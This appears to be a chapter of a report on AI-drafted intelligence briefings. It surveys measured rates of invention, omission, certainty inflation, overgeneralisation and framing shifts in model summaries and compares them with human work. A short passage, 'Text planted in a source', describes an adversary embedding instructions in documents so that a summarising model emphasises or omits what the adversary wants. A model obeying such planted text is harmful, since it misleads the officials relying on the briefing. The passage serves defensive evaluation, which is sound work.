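Readers can misunderstand a hedge even when a briefing keeps it. Sherman Kent, who led the board that produced the national estimates, described this problem in a 1964 essay, *Words of Estimative Probability*. In 1951 the board had called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". A senior State Department official later asked Kent what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds.

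Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the sentence what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from a 20 percent chance to an 80 percent chance, or from "unlikely" to "likely" on ODNI's present scale. Kent explained that people could agree on a vague phrase without discovering that they disagreed about the odds, so he proposed tying a small set of phrases to numerical ranges.

*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), by the former CIA analyst Richards Heuer, describes a 1970s experiment on how readers interpret expressions of probability. Researchers gave 23 NATO officers, all used to reading intelligence reports, sentences that were identical except for the expression of probability, and the officers wrote down the percentage they would attach to each. They largely agreed on "better than even" but differed widely on most of the others. A human drafter or a language model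 can therefore copy "probably" exactly and still leave two principals with different estimates.

### Why three failures give no error rate

In each of these cases, people who had access to the doubts wrote or approved text that lacked them. A fair test of a language model would therefore compare its drafts with those of trained staff who had the same sources and deadline, rather than with a perfect summary. People seldom cut caveats to save space, since removing "we judge" saves only two words. More often they had a minor reason, such as style or secrecy, and a strong expectation about what the evidence would show. A model that shortens text may lose caveats in other places.

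These cases cannot show how often human staff make such mistakes. Staff might lose an important caveat in one briefing out of ten or one out of 10,000, and either rate could produce three notorious failures over four decades. Investigators studied these briefings because the consequences were serious, and similar mistakes without serious consequences attract much less attention. In September 1964, two other American destroyers fired almost 300 rounds at radar contacts in the Gulf of Tonkin and claimed to have sunk as many as five vessels. Searchers found no debris, Johnson ordered no retaliation, and few people remember the incident.

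Hindsight is another problem, because a missing caveat looks more important once the claim has proved false. The Senate committee's staff tried to limit this by setting aside post-war discoveries, as far as they could, until they had analysed the earlier intelligence. They also found that the Iraq estimate's judgements on prohibited ballistic missiles were reasonable and matched the underlying reports. Calculating an error rate would require drawing briefings at random and checking each against its sources.

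## Measured errors of invention and omission

Researchers have checked language-model output against its source material in medicine, news and disaster relief, but almost never in intelligence work. In *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 studies related to the analysis of public information and cyber threats. More than twenty named hallucination as a concern, but only one measured how often a complete open-source intelligence system hallucinated. The rate was 4 percent, under conditions that Palmieri and colleagues call favourable and non-reproducible. Estimates of error rates in briefing drafts therefore have to come mostly from other fields.

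### Support and coverage

To measure faithfulness, a checker splits a summary into separate claims and looks for each one in the source. The checker can be a person or a second language model, known as a judging model. The score is either the share of claims that the source supports or, more strictly, the share of summaries in which every claim is supported. To measure coverage, the checker lists the facts in the source that the reader needed and calculates the share that the summary includes.

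Suppose a model condenses the launcher call to one sentence: "A supply officer said that two mobile missile launchers left the northern garrison on Tuesday night." A longer version adds that the launchers may be going to the annual exercise, which began in the same week last year.

| Fact in the call | Short summary | Longer summary |
|---|---|---|
| Two launchers left the northern garrison on Tuesday night | Included | Included |
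| They may be going to the annual exercise | Missing | Included |
| The exercise began in the same week last year | Missing | Included |
| The officer heard about the departure from a driver | Missing | Missing |
| **Support** | 100% | 100% |
| **Coverage** | 25% | 75% |

Every claim in both summaries is in the call, so both score perfectly on support. The longer one also covers most of the facts but still leaves out that the report is hearsay. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) points out that a fully supported summary can lack a qualification or condition that the source's meaning depends on.

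Giving important facts more weight would help, but only if graders agree on which facts are important. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had two models grade the importance of the same medical details. Their agreement was 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With a written guide, a different pair of models reached 0.66. An agency measuring coverage would probably need a similar guide, stating for example that second-hand sourcing always counts as critical.

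Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, trained a model on 5,000 hospital stays to predict which sentences in patient records doctors had included in their own summaries. Their software then looks for sentences that the model ranks highly but a generated summary lacks. An agency could train a similar tool on old briefings, but the tool would also learn the drafters' bad habits. If they had routinely cut "we judge", for example, it would rank that phrase as unimportant.

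Judging models are much better at detecting unsupported content than omissions. Fox and colleagues made pairs of medical notes that were identical except for one error, and tested how well eight judging-model designs could tell the flawed note from the intact one. The designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was an addition or alteration, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was an omission, where 0.5 is chance. Fox and colleagues think the question "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing to check. Results improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the two versions of this method still caught only 25 and 37 percent of the notes with omissions. An omission rate measured only by a judging model is therefore likely to be too low.

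Karkehabadi and colleagues tested for omissions differently, by changing a fact in the source and checking whether this affected how well the summary fit. If it made no difference, the summary probably left the fact out. On 80 matched pairs, this method scored only 0.59 to 0.62 after they allowed for harmless changes of wording, where 0.5 is again chance.

### How often models add unsupported claims

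The software company Vectara sells a program that detects hallucinations and uses it to rank language models. Each model summarises more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, or roughly 24,000 English words. Vectara instructs the model to use only the article and to keep the summary to at most a fifth of the article's length. The program scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

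When Vectara launched this version of the test in late 2025, Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3 percent. Google's new and much more capable Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4 were all above 10 percent. Rates were higher for complex texts, such as technical manuals, and tended to rise with article length. Part of that rise may be because longer articles allow longer summaries, with more claims that could be wrong.

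Google's FACTS Grounding test is harder to pass. As Google DeepMind (2024) first described it, judging models check whether a response properly addresses the request, and then whether the supplied document supports it. The first check prevents a model from scoring well by writing very little. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) reports pass rates of 74.2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 69.6 percent for GPT-5, 69.0 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 54.7 percent for Grok 4. Gemini 3 Pro scored clearly below its predecessor on this test but did better on the whole set of FACTS tests.

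These scores depend on the task and the judge as well as the model. Gemini 3 Pro failed 31 percent of the FACTS tasks, but its hallucination rate in Vectara's test was only 13.6 percent. The two tests use different tasks and judges, so both figures could be correct. Automated judging is also unreliable. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), which covers models that write from retrieved documents, notes that specialised detectors and judging models still have difficulty identifying hallucinations. According to the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), a judging model agrees with people much more often if it is first given other summaries of the same text in which people have marked the errors. In medicine, published error rates range from 1.47 to 61.6 percent, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting such studies.

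Stronger models have since replaced most of these, so the exact rates are out of date. The lack of steady improvement is the more useful finding. A model that reasons or recalls facts better may still be worse at keeping to a document, so an agency that upgrades its summarising tool can't assume the new version makes fewer errors of this kind.

### Omissions in clinical notes

The most careful counts come from medicine, where doctors can compare a note with everything said in a consultation. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports on 450 notes that GPT-4 wrote from transcripts of mock consultations. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript, then searched the transcript for relevant material missing from the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major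 if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

| | Inventions | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences affected | 191 of 12,999 in the notes | 1,712 of 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Rate | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| Average per note | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| Major errors | 84 (44%) | 286 (17%) |

The invention and omission percentages look closer than they should because they have different denominators. A transcript was nearly four times as long as its note, and it presumably included greetings and small talk that don't belong in a summary. Per note, omissions were about nine times as common as inventions. Asgari and colleagues stress that a single invention was more likely to be major than a single omission, but omissions were so common that major omissions outnumbered major inventions by more than three to one.

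For a rough comparison with the earlier illustration of forty claims, suppose a briefing draft has forty sentences and the same 1.47 percent rate of invention. If errors are independent, the draft has about a 45 percent chance of containing at least one invention and about a 23 percent chance of containing a major one, although an invention that is major for a patient may not be major for a principal.

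The number of errors depended heavily on the instructions given to GPT-4. Asgari and colleagues tried 18 set-ups on 25 consultations each. Over one series of changes, major omissions fell from 61 to none, and the final set-up produced 3 inventions and 54 minor omissions in 25 notes. Errors increased when GPT-4 first extracted a list of facts and wrote the note from that, which added a step where information could be lost or distorted. Major inventions rose to 25, compared with 4 under a simpler prompt, and major omissions rose from 24 to 47.

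The best result, no major omissions in 25 notes, is less secure than it looks. Even if the notes were a random sample, the true rate could be about one note in nine. Asgari and colleagues had also refined the instructions using errors from these consultations, so new consultations might well produce more errors.

Other clinical studies also find many omissions, but the counts vary widely. Lin and colleagues cite one in which clinicians reviewed 147 AI-generated chart summaries and flagged 46 omissions, about one for every three summaries, and 5 hallucinations. In another, 47 percent of GPT-4's emergency department summaries had omissions and 42 percent had hallucinations.

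Lin and colleagues' own test is closer to the problem of condensing many reports. The records in their collection covered all the notes from a hospital stay and averaged about 580 sentences. Gemini 2.5 Pro summarised 25 stays, and their software suggested up to ten possible omissions in each summary. At least one of two clinicians confirmed an average of 5.6 per summary as clinically meaningful, about 18 times the rate in the review of 147 summaries. The records, tools and standards differed, and the clinicians in Lin and colleagues' test were shown possible omissions instead of having to find them. A low count may partly mean that reviewers missed omissions, which is also a concern when people edit briefing drafts.

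Commercial products have similar problems. *One note in three* (Fox and colleagues, 2026) examined 565 notes on 142 consultations, written by three AI scribes, which are programs that draft a doctor's notes from a conversation. It found at least one verified failure in 31.3 percent of the notes. The largest group of failures involved missing or incorrect information about allergies and medication. Two of the products recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone calls, rewriting what the patient had said as something the doctor had found. Similarly, a briefing template with a heading for "observed activity" might lead a model to present the driver's story as an observation.

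People also make many such errors. Asgari and colleagues cite earlier research that found about one error and four omissions in each note written by a person, which is worse than the results from their own best set-up. Fox and colleagues applied a stricter standard to 53 clinicians' notes from the collection of consultations that Asgari and colleagues had used, and found an average of 10.7 material discrepancies per note, including doubts recorded as firm diagnoses. The measured human error rate therefore also depends heavily on the standard, so a claim that a model makes fewer errors than people means little unless the same checkers applied the same standard to both.

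### News answers drawn from several sources

A briefing often combines sources that disagree or date from different days. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested AI assistants on a similar problem for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and journalists rated 2,709 answers.

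They found a significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. In 31 percent the problem was sourcing, such as a cited page that did not support the claim. Accuracy was a significant problem in 20 percent and missing context in 14 percent. Gemini had significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, compared with 30 to 37 percent for the other three assistants. This gap was mainly due to sourcing, and all four assistants were within a few points of one another on accuracy.

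Error rates varied widely by question. Excluding sourcing problems, 47 percent of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had significant problems, as did 46 percent of answers about why the United States had bombed Yemen, compared with 9 percent of answers about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup. The Finnish broadcaster Yle noted that assistants often combined articles published at different times into one misleading account. In a crisis, a model could similarly combine Tuesday and Thursday reports of the same two launchers leaving and write that four had left.

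The assistants also changed quotations. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotes, 12 percent had significant errors in the quotes. In one case, the European Parliament had said that the criteria for joining the EU were "not up for negotiation", and Perplexity misquoted it as saying that Türkiye had not met them. A reader of a diplomatic briefing would take the altered quote as a criticism of Türkiye rather than a statement about the rules.

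The assistants had to find their own sources, so these figures are not error rates for summaries of supplied documents. Some failures came from searching, and a closed system with a fixed set of reports would avoid those. The journalists were also rating how the assistants treated their own organisations' work, which may have made them strict. Between December 2024 and mid-2025, the share of answers that the BBC rated as having significant problems fell from 51 to 37 percent. However, the BBC had used paid versions of some products in the first round, and ChatGPT and Perplexity showed no improvement in accuracy.

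### Situation reports that look complete

Kumar (2026), in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, studied situation reports, which are much closer to crisis briefings. Humanitarian organisations issue these reports during a disaster to tell responders about casualties, needs, blocked roads and what others are doing. Kumar compared 121 reports by professionals with 261 by language models on five disasters: Cyclone Idai in 2019, Hurricanes Irma and Maria and the Puebla earthquake in 2017, and the Kerala floods in 2018.

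The professional reports came from the United Nations, the Red Cross and other organisations. Two DeepSeek models, V4 Pro and V4 Flash, wrote the machine reports in August 2026. For each report, the model read up to 400 English-language Twitter posts from one day of the disaster. Half of the set-ups used only a general instruction, and the other half also listed the kinds of information to include.

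Kumar measured completeness against 15 categories drawn from the Idai reports, such as casualties, displacement, food and access. A language model proposed most of the categories, and Kumar edited and approved them. A judging model then gave each report 1 for every category present, 0.5 for every category partly present and 0 for every category absent. The report's score was the average.

With Gemini 3.7 Flash as the judge, reports on Cyclone Idai from the best machine set-up scored 0.827 for completeness and the professional reports scored 0.821. The difference was far from statistically significant (95 percent confidence interval −0.049 to 0.059), and three other judging models scored the professional reports higher. The judges were given only the first 20,000 characters of each report, which cut off more than half of the professional reports on Idai. When Kumar had 12 long reports judged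 in full, their scores rose by an average of 0.056, about nine times the machine's lead. By this measure, the machine reports were about as complete as the professional ones, but there is no good evidence that they were better.

Also, none of the measure's 15 categories records whether a report hedges an unconfirmed figure, because that kind of information was split among several smaller groups and did not make the shortlist. A report could therefore drop every "possibly" and still receive full marks.

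The results were very different when Kumar compared the numbers in the reports with official figures from the same day.

| Disaster | Official figures in the machine reports | Official casualty figures in the machine reports | Official figures in the posts | Machine reports' figures in the posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclone Idai | 11.0% | 33.0% | 14.3% | 85.4% |
| Hurricane Irma | 5.4% | 52.1% | 14.3% | 90.1% |
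| Hurricane Maria | 8.9% | 12.5% | 19.6% | 85.8% |

The machine reports contained about 21 percent of the official figures for Puebla and about 22 percent for Kerala, but Kumar had only eight pairs of reports to compare for each.

Most of the missing figures were not in the posts the models were given, so no model could have recovered them. The table's fourth column counts any matching number, so a post about 12 trucks would match an official report of 12 deaths. Kumar checked 25 of these matches by hand and only 4 were real, but 5 of 50 figures that the program had marked as absent were in the posts. If both error rates hold generally, the posts contained about one official figure in nine.

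Between 85 and 90 percent of the figures in the models' reports also appeared in the posts, and 24 of the 25 matches that Kumar checked were real. The reports might therefore score well on faithfulness to the posts while giving responders a poor picture of the disaster. Kumar suggests connecting such tools to the channels that carry official figures and using social media to identify places that need checking, but did not test this.

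The machine reports were also weaker on provenance (the date of the information, the issuing organisation, the report's number and its authority). The professionals' reports scored higher in all 12 combinations of disaster and judging model, by between 0.20 and 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. A collection of posts doesn't contain the issuing organisation's name and authority, so the issuing office has to add them. Kumar advises reviewers to check a draft's figures, dates and sources instead of its headings. For the launcher item, reviewers would ask when the launchers left and who saw them go, even if the draft has a full paragraph on troop movements.

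A draft's resemblance to old reports is a poor guide to its completeness. BERTScore, a standard measure of how closely a text matches a reference in meaning, fell as completeness rose for all three hurricanes and cyclones, partly because more complete reports were longer. An agency that chose a tool because its drafts resembled past briefings could get one that omits more.

Kumar's study has several limits. The posts were a small English-language sample of what people wrote at the time, all the machine reports came from one company's models, and only Kumar checked the judges' ratings by hand. Intelligence staff would normally have much better sources than Twitter, but they too can receive a well-organised draft whose sources lack the important figures, and they won't be able to tell this from its layout.

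### Text planted in a source

An adversary may also write some of the sources. If a foreign service posts the same false story about the launchers on several websites, a model may summarise it accurately and report that several sources agree. The summary would receive a perfect score for being supported by its sources. The adversary can also plant instructions to the model in a document. Because the user's request and the documents reach the model as one sequence of tokens, the model may follow those instructions and emphasise or leave out whatever the adversary wanted.

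Ordinary tests of faithfulness reveal little about the risk from tampered documents, because they use untampered ones. Palmieri and colleagues found research on poisoned threat data and on misinformation in open-source communities, but none of the papers presenting an intelligence system included tests against such attacks.

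## Measured changes in certainty and framing

A summarized claim can pass a faithfulness test and still sound more certain, cover more cases or seem more alarming than the original. Suppose an analyst's report contains one sentence about fuelling at the northern garrison, and three offices in turn use a model to shorten what they receive. The wording below is invented.

| Stage | Text | What changed |
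|---|---|---|
| Analyst's report | "According to a driver, crews at the northern garrison may have started fuelling two missiles on Tuesday night." | |
| First rewrite | "Crews at the northern garrison reportedly started fuelling two missiles on Tuesday night." | "May have" is gone, and "reportedly" has replaced the driver. |
| Second rewrite | "Crews at the northern garrison are fuelling missiles." | Two missiles on one night have become missiles in general, and the past has become the present. |
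| Third rewrite | "The northern garrison is readying its missiles." | "Readying" suggests that the garrison means to fire them. |

The first rewrite shows certainty inflation, which means expressing more certainty than the source. The second is mainly an overgeneralisation, a claim that covers more cases or a longer period than the original. The third changes the framing, which is the impression a text gives of the same events. Each version is close to the one before it, so a reviewer who compares only the last two might well approve the sentence.

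### How often rewriting changes certainty

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how often models change the certainty of a text when they should only restate it. They write c for the certainty that a text expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1, and define the certainty difference as

δ = c(output) − c(source).

If the analyst's sentence scored 0.4 and the first rewrite 0.7, δ would be 0.3. A negative δ means the rewrite sounds less certain than the source. Certainty distortion is the share of rewrites in which δ is not zero.

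A single sentence's certainty is hard to score reliably, so Belem and colleagues estimated only the difference in certainty between each source and its rewrite. A judging model, GPT-5.4 mini, compared the two texts without labels showing which was which. It chose one of five answers, ranging from one text being clearly more certain to the other being clearly more certain, with "no clear difference" in the middle. It judged every pair twice, once in each order, and a pair counted as a tie if the two answers picked different texts as more certain. The distortion rate counts slight and large shifts equally, so a rate of 50 percent does not mean that half the rewrites were seriously misleading.

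To check the judge, Belem and colleagues had 129 people collectively compare 240 of the pairs. Their agreement was only about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge's answers had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the average human view, compared with 0.34 for the average individual. The judge is therefore about as good as a person at a task on which people often disagree. Its averages over hundreds of sentences are more reliable than its answer for any one sentence.

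The test used 397 sentences from scientific papers and 800 from radiologists' reports on chest X-rays. Half of the radiology sentences contained a hedge or a similar marker. Five models paraphrased all the sentences. They also rewrote the scientific ones as if for *The New York Times* and put the radiology ones into plain language for patients.

| Certainty distortion | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, plain language | Average |
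|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 37.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 49.4% |

When writing in news style, the Claude and Gemini models often used phrases such as "Researchers have" and firmer verbs such as "discovered". GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the scientists' "We find". A house style that calls for short, firm sentences in briefings might have a similar effect, although Belem and colleagues did not test one.

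Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. GPT-5.4 nano raised it three times as often as it lowered it on radiology sentences, but was roughly balanced on scientific ones. Llama 3.3 was also roughly balanced on scientific sentences, but on radiology sentences it lowered certainty more often than it raised it.

Four of the five models raised the certainty of 50 to 75 percent of the least certain scientific sentences, but lowered the certainty of only 20 to 50 percent of the most certain ones. Room to move in either direction does not explain this gap, because the most certain sentences could fall as far as the least certain could rise. Intelligence reports on a developing crisis probably contain many uncertain sentences.

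It is unclear why the models do this. Belem and colleagues suggest that a general scientific claim resembles text from a model's training, so the model may fall back on familiar, firmer phrasing, whereas it has no prior information about one patient's lungs. If so, a model might distort a report on one garrison on one night less than a judgement about a country's nuclear doctrine. But the researchers found no meaningful correlation between whether a model already supports a claim and whether it inflates that claim. The effect also remained when they compared rewrites of similar length, so shortening does not fully explain it.

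### Repeated rewriting, larger models and whole documents

Briefing text often goes through several rewrites. Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times and compared every version with the original. For radiology sentences, the share that sounded more certain than the original grew with repeated paraphrasing. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it rose from 20 percent after one paraphrase to 40 percent after five.

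The share of sentences that sounded surer grew more slowly than simple compounding would predict. If each paraphrase had independently inflated a fifth of the sentences that were still intact, about 67 percent would have sounded surer after five. The share that sounded less sure stayed almost flat, so the shifts did not cancel out. For scientific sentences, nearly all the change came with the first paraphrase. The radiology sentences had about three times as many markers of uncertainty per 100 words, so more were left for later paraphrases to remove. A heavily hedged intelligence assessment may be more like the radiology sentences in this respect.

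Larger models reduced distortion in some cases but did not eliminate it. In news style, distortion fell from 74.8 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, and from 75.3 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 69.5 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash. OpenAI's full GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than GPT-5.4 nano, at 46.1 percent compared with 44.3 percent. On radiology paraphrases, Opus 4.7 was barely better than Haiku 4.5, at 27.4 percent compared with 29.1 percent.

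The direction of the change also varied. When GPT-5.4 rewrote the scientific findings in news style, 15 percent sounded more certain and 31 percent less certain. When it paraphrased radiology sentences, 16 percent sounded more certain and 3 percent less certain. An agency that tested this model on one kind of text could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about another. Developers have since released stronger models, which need their own tests.

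Most of these results concern single sentences, but a briefing draft condenses whole documents. Belem and colleagues also gave the five original models 500 academic abstracts, in tasks that included summarising them as if for a literature review. Between 15.0 and 24.8 percent of the claims changed in certainty, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 21 percent of claims sound more certain. At that rate, a one-page summary with ten claims would overstate the certainty of about two. For full radiology findings, only 2 to 5 percent of sentences changed in certainty.

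These document-level rates are less reliable than the others. The judge first had to match each claim in the source with its counterpart in the output, and Belem and colleagues had checked the single-sentence procedure against human ratings but not this one. The rates also exclude claims that the model left out of its output. All the material was in English and came from science or medicine, so these figures do not measure error rates for intelligence reports.

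### Hedges in speech

In an intercepted phone call, unlike in a written assessment, people express doubt by saying "kind of" or "I wonder", trailing off and correcting themselves. Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026), in *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, examined what happens to such language when a model summarises it. They used 74 long Japanese medical videos, classing 64 as misleading and 10 as sound.

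Overall, the summaries read more like polished explanations than firmer claims. Conversational hedges fell to less than a fifth of their rate in the transcripts, while formal hedges such as "in some cases" became somewhat more common. Words expressing certainty and tentativeness both became rarer, and institutional and technical terms took up a larger share of the text.

This polish may hide signs that a speaker is unreliable. Wake and colleagues had another model classify each video as misleading or sound. It correctly labelled 63 of the 64 misleading videos from the full transcripts, but only 32 from the summaries. Part of the drop came from a general tendency to label more videos sound when working from summaries, since the model also correctly labelled 8 of the 10 sound videos from summaries and only 4 from transcripts. But it also became much worse at telling the two groups apart.

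The experiment does not show that the missing hedges caused the errors, because the summaries had also lost emotional language, personal detail and much else. The summarising model was small and old, and one person assigned all the labels. But the result bears directly on the launcher call. If the supply officer says "he thinks, or maybe he heard, I don't know, that they're going north", a summary might read "the launchers may be going north". This keeps a hedge, but the reader can't tell how unsure the officer sounded, and counting hedges would not reveal that loss.

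### Claims that grow broader

A summary can keep the original's hedges and still overstate a finding by leaving out its conditions. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) gives the example of a trial in which a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide was better than a placebo at improving blood sugar control over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for such patients, and left out the dose, the placebo comparison and the 26-week period.

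Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three changes of this kind, all of which could occur in a briefing.

- A statement about a particular group or number becomes a statement about a whole category. "Two crews were fuelling missiles" becomes "crews fuel missiles during exercises".
- The past tense becomes the present. "The missiles were unfuelled on Tuesday" becomes "the missiles are unfuelled", which may be false by Thursday.
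- A description becomes a recommendation. A report that launchers have moved becomes advice to raise the alert level.

The study covered 4,900 summaries by ten models of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading journals. The table gives the share of 100 medical abstracts for which a model's summary drew a broader conclusion than the abstract did. Some models received only a simple request for a summary. Others also received a request to work step by step and another to avoid inaccuracies.

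| Model | Simple request | Step by step | Avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 26% | 8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 51% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 58% | 61% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 57% | 73% |

Newer models often broadened conclusions more than older ones. Broad conclusions appeared in 31 more of Llama 2's summaries than in the medical abstracts they summarized, and in 69 more of Llama 3.3's. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that training on human ratings may have caused this, if raters preferred confident and widely applicable answers, but they did not test that explanation.

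Only the Claude models produced summaries that did not differ significantly from the originals in how often they contained broad conclusions. Even so, with the simple request, Claude 3.7 Sonnet broadened the conclusions of 22 abstracts and narrowed those of only 2. A later and smaller Claude model was also among the worst in Belem and colleagues' news-style test. An agency cannot assume that models from a developer that did well on scope will also do well on certainty.

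A summary can make a broader claim than its source and still be correct. Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries with their sources but did not judge whether the evidence justified the broader claims. Readers may also interpret an unquantified statement differently, since "children like sweets" could refer to some, most or all children. *Generics in science communication* (2026) compares how laypeople, scientists and models interpret such statements, and warns that chatbots may summarise findings in ways that scientists would consider too broad.

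### Changed framing

Framing is harder to measure than certainty, because two accounts of the same events can give different impressions even when both are accurate. Researchers have mostly used a crude proxy, whether a text comes across as positive, negative or neutral. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) found that summaries differed from their sources on this measure in 26.42 percent of cases, averaged over six models. Most of the models were small, and all are now old.

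An earlier version of the work, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* by Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), gives more detail on four of the models. The models summarised 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics, and GPT-4o mini classified each source and summary. Between 21.9 and 26.2 percent of the interview summaries fell into a different category from their source. The most common change was from negative to neutral (8.9 to 13.1 percent of summaries), followed by neutral to negative (7.3 to 8.6 percent). Full reversals were very rare. A model might therefore make one worrying report sound routine and one routine report sound worrying, and these changes would mostly cancel out in an average over many briefings.

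Models also tend to emphasise the beginning of a text. Alessa and colleagues counted a summary as skewed if it was noticeably more similar to the first third of its source than to the middle third. In the published version, 10.12 percent of summaries met this test. This is a concern for intelligence reports because doubts often appear late in the text, as they did in the Iraq estimate of 2002.

Alessa and colleagues also tested the effect on 70 readers, who saw either original product reviews or generated summaries of them. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, readers of the summaries said they would buy the product in 84 percent of cases, compared with 52 percent for readers of the originals. That is a gap of 32 percentage points, which means summary readers were about 60 percent more likely to say they would buy, although both the university and the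 published abstract describe the difference as "32% more likely".

The researchers chose examples with extreme changes of framing, such as from negative to positive. The experiment therefore shows that a drastic change can alter a stated choice about headphones or a radio, but not how much an ordinary summary would affect such choices. Officials also have more reason than shoppers to ask for the original.

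### How people compare

Science journalism offers a rough human baseline, since journalists also condense hedged findings for readers who will not see the source. Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, matched findings in papers with the same findings in news stories and tweets. Raters with a degree in a relevant field scored how certain each version sounded. The score changed in 60 percent of pairs, and it rose in 33 percent of the pairs with news stories. When the researchers reduced the scale to two categories, 15 percent of certain findings became uncertain and 13 percent of uncertain ones became certain.

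By that measure, journalists look similar to the original versions of the GPT, Claude and Gemini models, which raised certainty in 23 to 50 percent of cases in Belem and colleagues' news-style test. But when they ran their own judge on human-written news from the same collection of findings, it detected a change in 23.9 percent of cases, compared with 44.3 to 75.3 percent for the models.

Wührl and colleagues' raters scored each finding separately and often disagreed, so some of the changes they recorded may reflect different raters rather than different wording. Belem and colleagues' judge instead saw both versions together and treated conflicting answers as a tie. Belem and colleagues' comparison of people with models is fairer because it applies the same measure to both, and it suggests that the models changed certainty two to three times as often as people did. However, the journalists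 had a different task and may have had more information than the one sentence.

Trained specialists are less likely than language models to broaden a study's conclusions when they summarize it. Peters and Chin-Yee compared model-generated summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries of the same articles in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where experts write for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain broad conclusions. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95 percent confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). This comparison covered only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, not the more careful Claude models. *Journal Watch* is probably a better stand-in for an intelligence office than a newspaper is, because its writers know the subject and have less reason to attract attention.

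Exaggeration by human writers also carries over from one document to the next. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from British universities with the research papers and 668 news stories. According to *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news*, 33 percent of the releases made a stronger claim about cause and effect than the research supported. When a release exaggerated in this way, 81 percent of the news stories did too, and when it did not, 82 percent of the stories were also accurate.

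*The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the study with releases from 2014 and 2015 and found almost the same pattern. News stories overstated causation in 82 percent of cases when the release had done so and in 16 percent when it had not. Some findings may be easier to exaggerate than others, so copying may not explain the whole gap. Still, the figures give little reason to expect that someone who later works from a summary will restore a caveat it left out.

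### Instructions and settings

The easiest remedy is to ask the model to be careful, but the results conflict. In Peters and Chin-Yee's test, asking models to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with the simple request, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracies may make them more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one.

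Belem and colleagues had more success with scientific sentences. They added three instructions in turn, telling the models to preserve the meaning, to add nothing unsupported and to preserve the certainty of the original. Together these reduced average distortion from 50.6 to 40.1 percent for paraphrases and from 64.3 to 41.9 percent for news-style rewrites. With only the first two instructions, the models still tended towards greater certainty. Adding the third roughly balanced increases and decreases.

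About 40 percent of the rewrites still differed from their source, and half of the errors now made the text sound less sure. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in the average, so an office that looked only at the average would think the problem was solved, even if one briefing overstated a rumour and another played down a confirmed launch.

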